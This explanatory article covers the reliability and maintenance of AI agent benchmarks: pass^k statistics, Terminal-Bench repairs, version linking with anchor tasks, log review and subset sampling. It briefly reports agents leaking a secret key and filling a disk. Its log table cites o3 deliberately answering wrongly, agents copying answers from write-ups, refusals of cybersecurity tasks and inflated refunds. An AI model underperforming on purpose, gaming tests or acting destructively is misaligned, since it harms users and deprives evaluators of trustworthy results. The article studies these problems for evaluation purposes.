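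Some agents also did damage. One pushed a secret access key to a shared code repository along with a project. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk, even though it had detected that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space. Separate safety reports record such side effects, so a reader who sees only the completion rate would miss them.

The benchmark still doesn't measure real work. Trained annotators, not practitioners, designed about 90 percent of the tasks, and only six tasks test whether an agent asks for help when it should. Evaluators also run it differently. The original tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulate the user and judge some of the output. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used one Qwen model as agent, user and judge, and let the agent run shell commands, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

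### Succeeding every time or at least once

If an agent passes a task 80 percent of the time and the runs are independent, its chance of passing eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of eight straight passes, it would need to pass 98.7 percent of the time.

The chance of at least one pass in eight runs is 1 − 0.2⁸, or 99.9997 percent. This measure is often called pass@k. It uses the same runs as pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. For a task with c passes in n runs, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Pass@k is useful when someone can easily pick out the good attempt, for example when a program can check a mathematical proof. It would be misleading for refunds, where seven wrong attempts might each send money to someone.

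An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails unpredictably or always on the same tasks. Suppose agent A has an 80 percent chance of passing each task, while agent B always passes 80 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both average 80 percent, but if each task is run eight times, agent A passes all eight runs on only about 17 percent of tasks, compared with 80 percent for agent B. Agent B is much easier to use because a customer can learn which tasks not to give it.

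Roig ran most of the models eight times on a benchmark of office-type tasks and reported how much each overall score varied. This is better than a single run, but an agent with a stable total can still be unreliable on individual tasks. On Roig's 570 items, agent A's total would typically vary by only about 1.7 points between runs, even though the agent would have a one-in-five chance of failing each item. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the same tasks and report results for each one.

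The 17 percent figure is also correct only if the runs are independent. If a failed login server affects all eight runs, the failures happen together, so the chance of eight passes in a row is higher than 17 percent, but all eight runs can also fail on the same day.

### Why benchmarks can understate usefulness

In METR's study, agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. For example, if a maintainer could ask the agent to follow the project's naming rules, a rejected patch might be merged within minutes.

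Users can also choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent passes 90 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of unusual ones. It would score 50 percent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but a user who assigns it only routine work would see it pass 90 percent of its tasks. In the research experiment, the agents did the engineering well but chose poor directions, so a researcher who redirected them after the first few hours might have got useful work from them, though Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this.

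Whether delegation saves time depends on more than the success rate. Let t be the time a person needs for the task, p the chance that the agent's result is usable, and c the time spent on instructions and checking. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the task alone, delegation saves time when

c < pt.

An agent that succeeds at 83.5 percent of two-minute tasks saves time on average only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 100 seconds per task. With a success rate of 20.6 percent on 96-minute tasks, an agent can save time even if instructions and checking take almost 20 minutes. The second agent could therefore be more useful despite its much lower score, provided that the user can recognise a bad result and no failure does lasting harm.

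But checking can take longer than people expect. An earlier METR study found that AI slowed open-source developers in early 2025, when the best models could resolve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers handled twice as many pull requests mostly by approving more of them without comment.

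## How can a benchmark be kept valid after release?

A benchmark can lose validity after release even if nobody edits it, because the software it depends on changes and agents find correct solutions that its graders reject. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 led to repairs in 28 of its 89 tasks, and some agents' scores on the repaired version differed from their original scores by up to 12 points. Repairs make it harder to compare new scores with old ones, so developers have to plan how to link the versions.

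### Faults in a carefully checked benchmark

Before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, people and language models reviewed its tasks and testers looked for exploits, but within months its public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted the faults into three classes, and some tasks had faults of more than one class.

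| Fault | Revised tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and check disagree | 16 | The check required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this |
| Task drift | 12 | A code package or web page that the task relies on changed after release |
| Environment fault | 8 | The memory limit was so tight that even a correct solution could fail |

More careful checking before release could have caught many of the mismatches, but not the drift, which hadn't happened yet.

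The audit used three language-model agents. The first collected each task's files, the logs of earlier runs and public bug reports. The second classified the fault and drafted a repair. The third challenged that conclusion and reran the reference solution, a known correct answer that should always pass. The agents could only propose changes, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which to accept.

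Rerunning the reference solutions is most useful for detecting drift. Cheaper models agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted, but a reference solution that used to pass and now fails is clear evidence that something has changed.

The agents' judgements were useful for finding tasks that might be faulty, but not for confirming that they were. Going by the reported precision and recall, the agents flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers revised 20, and missed 8 others that the maintainers revised. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their reports helped the maintainers decide what to revise. A better test used 34 randomly chosen tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, and people reviewed every task. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 flags, but also found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader whose verdict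 varied between runs.

Repairs involve choices too. If the mock shop's grader rejects "18 Mill Ln", the developer can change the instruction to require full street names or change the grader to accept the abbreviation. In its repaired edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the company Z.ai usually changed the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test, because an instruction that states what the grader accepts can reveal part of the solution. Two repaired editions of one benchmark can therefore differ in difficulty.

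### What the repairs did to scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the old version and the repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agents' ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places.

The pass rates of the revised tasks imply that the average score rose by about 4 points. Most of the change came from five tasks whose graders had rejected valid solutions. On one, which asks for a single file that works as both a C and a Python program, the pass rate rose from 5 to 80 percent. Some repairs lowered pass rates. A text-formatting task fell from 53 to 37 percent because its old check had no correct text to compare answers with and had passed wrong ones.

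Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained much more from the repairs than most agents, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them helped only agents that could solve them. The old version had therefore understated the gap between strong and weak agents.

The time limit also affected scores. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminal-Bench's own, Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed. Changing only the time limit therefore changes what the benchmark measures, and a developer who does this should give the benchmark a new version number.

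### Comparing scores across versions

Leaving faulty tasks in a benchmark keeps the same known errors in every score, but if the developer repairs them, a new agent may score higher because of the repairs. Adding new tasks, as dated task streams do, causes the same problem.

Test developers deal with this by linking versions. They can keep some tasks, called anchors, the same in both versions, or they can give both versions to the same test-takers. The second method is easier with AI than with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that people can rarely answer every question, whereas the same models can attempt them all.

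Suppose version 1 of the mock shop benchmark has 100 tasks. Version 2 keeps 40 of them as anchors and replaces the other 60. The developer reruns two older agents, A and B, and tests two new ones, C and D.

| Agent | Version 1 score | Anchors passed (of 40) | New tasks passed (of 60) | Version 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (older) | 50% | 20 | 24 | 44% |
| B (older) | 70% | 28 | 36 | 64% |
| C (new) | Not run | 32 | 42 | 74% |
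| D (new) | Not run | 38 | 36 | 74% |

Both older agents score 6 points lower on version 2, so C's 74 percent corresponds to about 80 percent on version 1. C scores 10 points higher than B on version 2, but comparing C's version 2 score with B's version 1 score would show a gain of only 4 points.

D has the same total as C, so the conversion also gives it 80 percent. But suppose the anchors leaked and D was trained on their solutions. D passes as many new tasks as B, so its whole 10-point lead over B comes from the anchors.

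A, B and C each score 10 percentage points lower on the new tasks than on the anchors, while D scores 35 points lower (60 percent against 95). If the developer had linked the versions using only D, without rerunning the older agents, the new tasks would have seemed 35 points harder than the anchors. An honest agent that passed 60 percent of the new tasks would then have received credit for passing 95 percent of the old ones.

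Keeping anchors private reduces this risk. Rerunning older agents also helps because their models can't have learned from a later leak, although agents with web access could still look up the answers. But providers retire old models, so a developer who wants to use one as a link needs to rerun it while it is still available.

The anchors should range from easy to hard. If C passed all 40, we would know only that its ability is above the range they can measure. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem by generating new tasks near such a model's limit and placing them on the scale that the anchors define.

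### How good are real links?

For Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues fitted the line

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

The line converts an old score of 60 percent to 64.5 percent. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, so a conversion can be badly wrong for a single agent. The line is more useful for describing the average effect of the repairs than for replacing a rerun.

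Costa (2026) compared two versions of METR's time horizon, using seven models with estimates on both, in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new estimates against the old was 1.206 (95 percent confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. Multiplying every old estimate by the same factor would therefore be wrong, and joining old and new results into one trend could make progress appear faster than it does on either version alone.

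Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and Costa's method ignores errors in the old estimates. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, if the spread and noise stay the same. Few benchmarks have that many, but developers can learn more from a smaller set by including weak, middling and strong models.

### What logs reveal

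Maintainers can learn why agents fail by reading logs. To support their case for this practice, Kirgis and colleagues went through hundreds of logs from public leaderboards and compared the problems they saw with reports from METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| What the logs revealed | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agents found the answers in online write-ups | The score was too high |
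| The scaffold for a cybersecurity test lacked some code packages | The score was too low, and installing them raised it by 10 percent |
| Models refused cybersecurity tasks or stopped engaging | Refusals counted as a lack of ability |
| OpenAI's o3 deliberately answered science questions wrongly | The score was too low |
| Agents charged or refunded more than double the correct amount | The score didn't show how costly the errors were |

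They also used logs to check the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with results from 13 models. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used language models to find failures that seemed to be caused by the benchmark, and people checked each task. They found faults in 25 tasks: nine answer keys that broke the airline's policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight database or grading errors.

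Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies that agents had passed only about 1.6 percent of the faulty tasks all five times. The rise is partly a result of the method, since the search for faulty tasks started with tasks that agents failed. The 40 percent applies to the 25 remaining tasks, and agents might do better or worse on repaired versions of the others.

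### Cost, privacy and unreliable readers

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had unusually thorough checks, but almost a third of its tasks still needed repairs. This is good evidence against relying on design alone, as some critics do when they argue that developers should build better benchmarks instead of reading logs.

Cost is a more serious objection, since a single log can run to a million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a log costs less than producing another one. Suppose a run has 100 steps and its log grows evenly to 100,000 tokens. The agent rereads the log so far at each step, which adds up to about 5 million tokens, while a model judge reads the 100,000 tokens once. Providers' discounts for repeated text narrow the gap, and people still have to check some of the judge's labels. But most groups that can pay for the runs can also afford to read a sample of the logs.

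Automated readers make many mistakes. For the airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues compared the output of two models with their own manual labels and with the earlier manual review by Cuadron and colleagues.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that matched the manual labels | Faulty tasks found (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 24 |
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 20 | 20 |

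The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but flagged many that people considered sound. A developer who deleted everything GPT-5 flagged would have only 15 tasks left. The models' high detection rate may be overstated, because the people saw automated labels before making their own. But the two human groups disagreed with each other on 9 of the 50 tasks, almost as many as the 10 on which Sonnet disagreed with the manual labels, so part of the problem is that experts don't agree on what counts as a fault.

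The accuracy a reader needs depends on the question. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a customer's database, a reader that raises many false alarms is acceptable because people can check each one. Estimating how much cheating inflates a score requires few false alarms and few missed cases. The evaluator also has to compare passed and failed runs, since cheating that occurs only in failed runs doesn't raise the score.

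Logs can contain personal data, trade secrets and solutions to the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the logs. That seems sensible, though removing too much could hide the instruction or action that explains a failure. Publishing logs openly is particularly risky for anchor tasks, because the log of a successful run shows how to solve the task.

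### Can evaluators run fewer tasks?

Rerunning older agents and repeating runs cost money, so evaluators may want to use only part of a benchmark. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) used published results from ten agent benchmarks to test 14 ways of choosing tasks, none of which required earlier results from any agent.

One method, Category Partition, groups tasks by features such as their type, code project and length, then takes one task from each group in turn. Another uses a language model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty and picks the hardest tasks first. The table shows the median error in agents' estimated success rates when evaluators run a fifth of the tasks.

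| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random choice | Category Partition | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 of 500 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points | 25.8 points |
| USACO (programming contests) | 62 of 307 | 4.2 points | 13.8 points | 29.3 points |
| Online Mind2Web | 48 of 240 | 4.8 points | 1.7 points | 26.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 18 of 89 | 7.7 points | 4.1 points | 18.0 points |
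| τ-bench airline | 10 of 50 | 10.8 points | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |

Category Partition would have cut the cost of testing GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points, though this is one of the better cases. On small benchmarks, a fifth of the tasks is too few for a reliable estimate, however they are chosen.

Picking the hardest tasks is useful for debugging. On SWE-bench Verified, it exposed a median of 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 when tasks were picked at random. But the success rate on the hardest tasks is a poor guide to performance on the full benchmark, and harder tasks also cost more to run.

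Category Partition had a lower error than random choice on seven of the ten benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because it picks the same subset for every agent, so one lucky subset can lower its error for all of them. A single random subset per benchmark would have a lower error than the random average on at least seven of ten benchmarks about a third of the time. The method also gives small groups too much weight. On SWE-bench Verified, the five largest of its 89 groups hold 35 percent of the tasks but can supply at most 10 of the first 100. Weighting each result by the size of its group would correct this.

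Random choice is therefore the safer default, and evaluators can calculate its error in advance. If an agent passes about 73 percent of 500 tasks, a random 100 give a standard error of

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 100 × 0.8) ≈ 4.0 percentage points,

where the factor 0.8 reflects the share of tasks left out. The 95 percent margin is about 8 points. That is good enough to notice that an update has broken an agent, but not to rank two leading agents that differ by 3 points.

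Evaluators can use results from earlier models to predict a model's full benchmark score from a small sample of questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 language-model benchmarks and found that predictions were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit the method. Prediction can save money on routine checks of familiar models, but evaluators should run the full benchmark on a new frontier model.

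### What a usable report states

Readers can't interpret a score without knowing which test produced it. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of changes. They also recommend giving each task a digest, a short code that changes if anyone edits the task's files. Costa adds that a report should state the exact model, scaffold, tools, judge and budget, and how versions were linked. The table shows an example report for agent C, with invented figures.

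| Item | Entry for agent C |
|---|---|
| Version | Shop benchmark 2.0, 100 tasks, 40 unchanged from 1.0, with a digest for each |
| Agent | Exact model and scaffold versions, prompts, tools and settings |
| Grader | A program that compares database states, version 2.0 |
| Budget | 20 minutes and 200,000 tokens per run; 8 percent of runs reached a limit |
| Repeats | Five runs per task; 74 percent passed on average, 55 percent of tasks passed all five |
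| Uncertainty | 95 percent confidence interval of 67 to 81 percent, calculated over tasks |
| Exclusions | 15 of 500 runs left out after server crashes; 72 percent if they count as failures |
| Variants | 78 percent with the address button on the page, 70 percent with it in a menu |
| Link to version 1.0 | About 80 percent, based on reruns of two older agents |

The uncertainty has to be calculated across tasks because five runs of one task aren't five independent tests of ability. Linking scores to version 1.0 adds more error, and two older agents are too few to estimate that error well.

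Excluding runs can affect a benchmark's scores as much as any repair. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents failed, they left out about 27 percent of the runs because of infrastructure errors such as crashed environments and interrupted connections. If 27 of 100 runs crash and 44 of the other 73 pass, the success rate is 60 percent without the crashed runs and 44 percent if they count as failures. Leaving them out is reasonable if the agent had nothing to do with the crashes, but an agent that fills the computer's memory may have caused its own crash.

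Developers should also publish the verdict for every task and run, which doesn't require releasing the logs. If someone later finds a broken task, anyone can recalculate old scores without it. If the maintainers repair the task instead, they only need to rerun the agents on that task, provided nothing else in the setup has changed.
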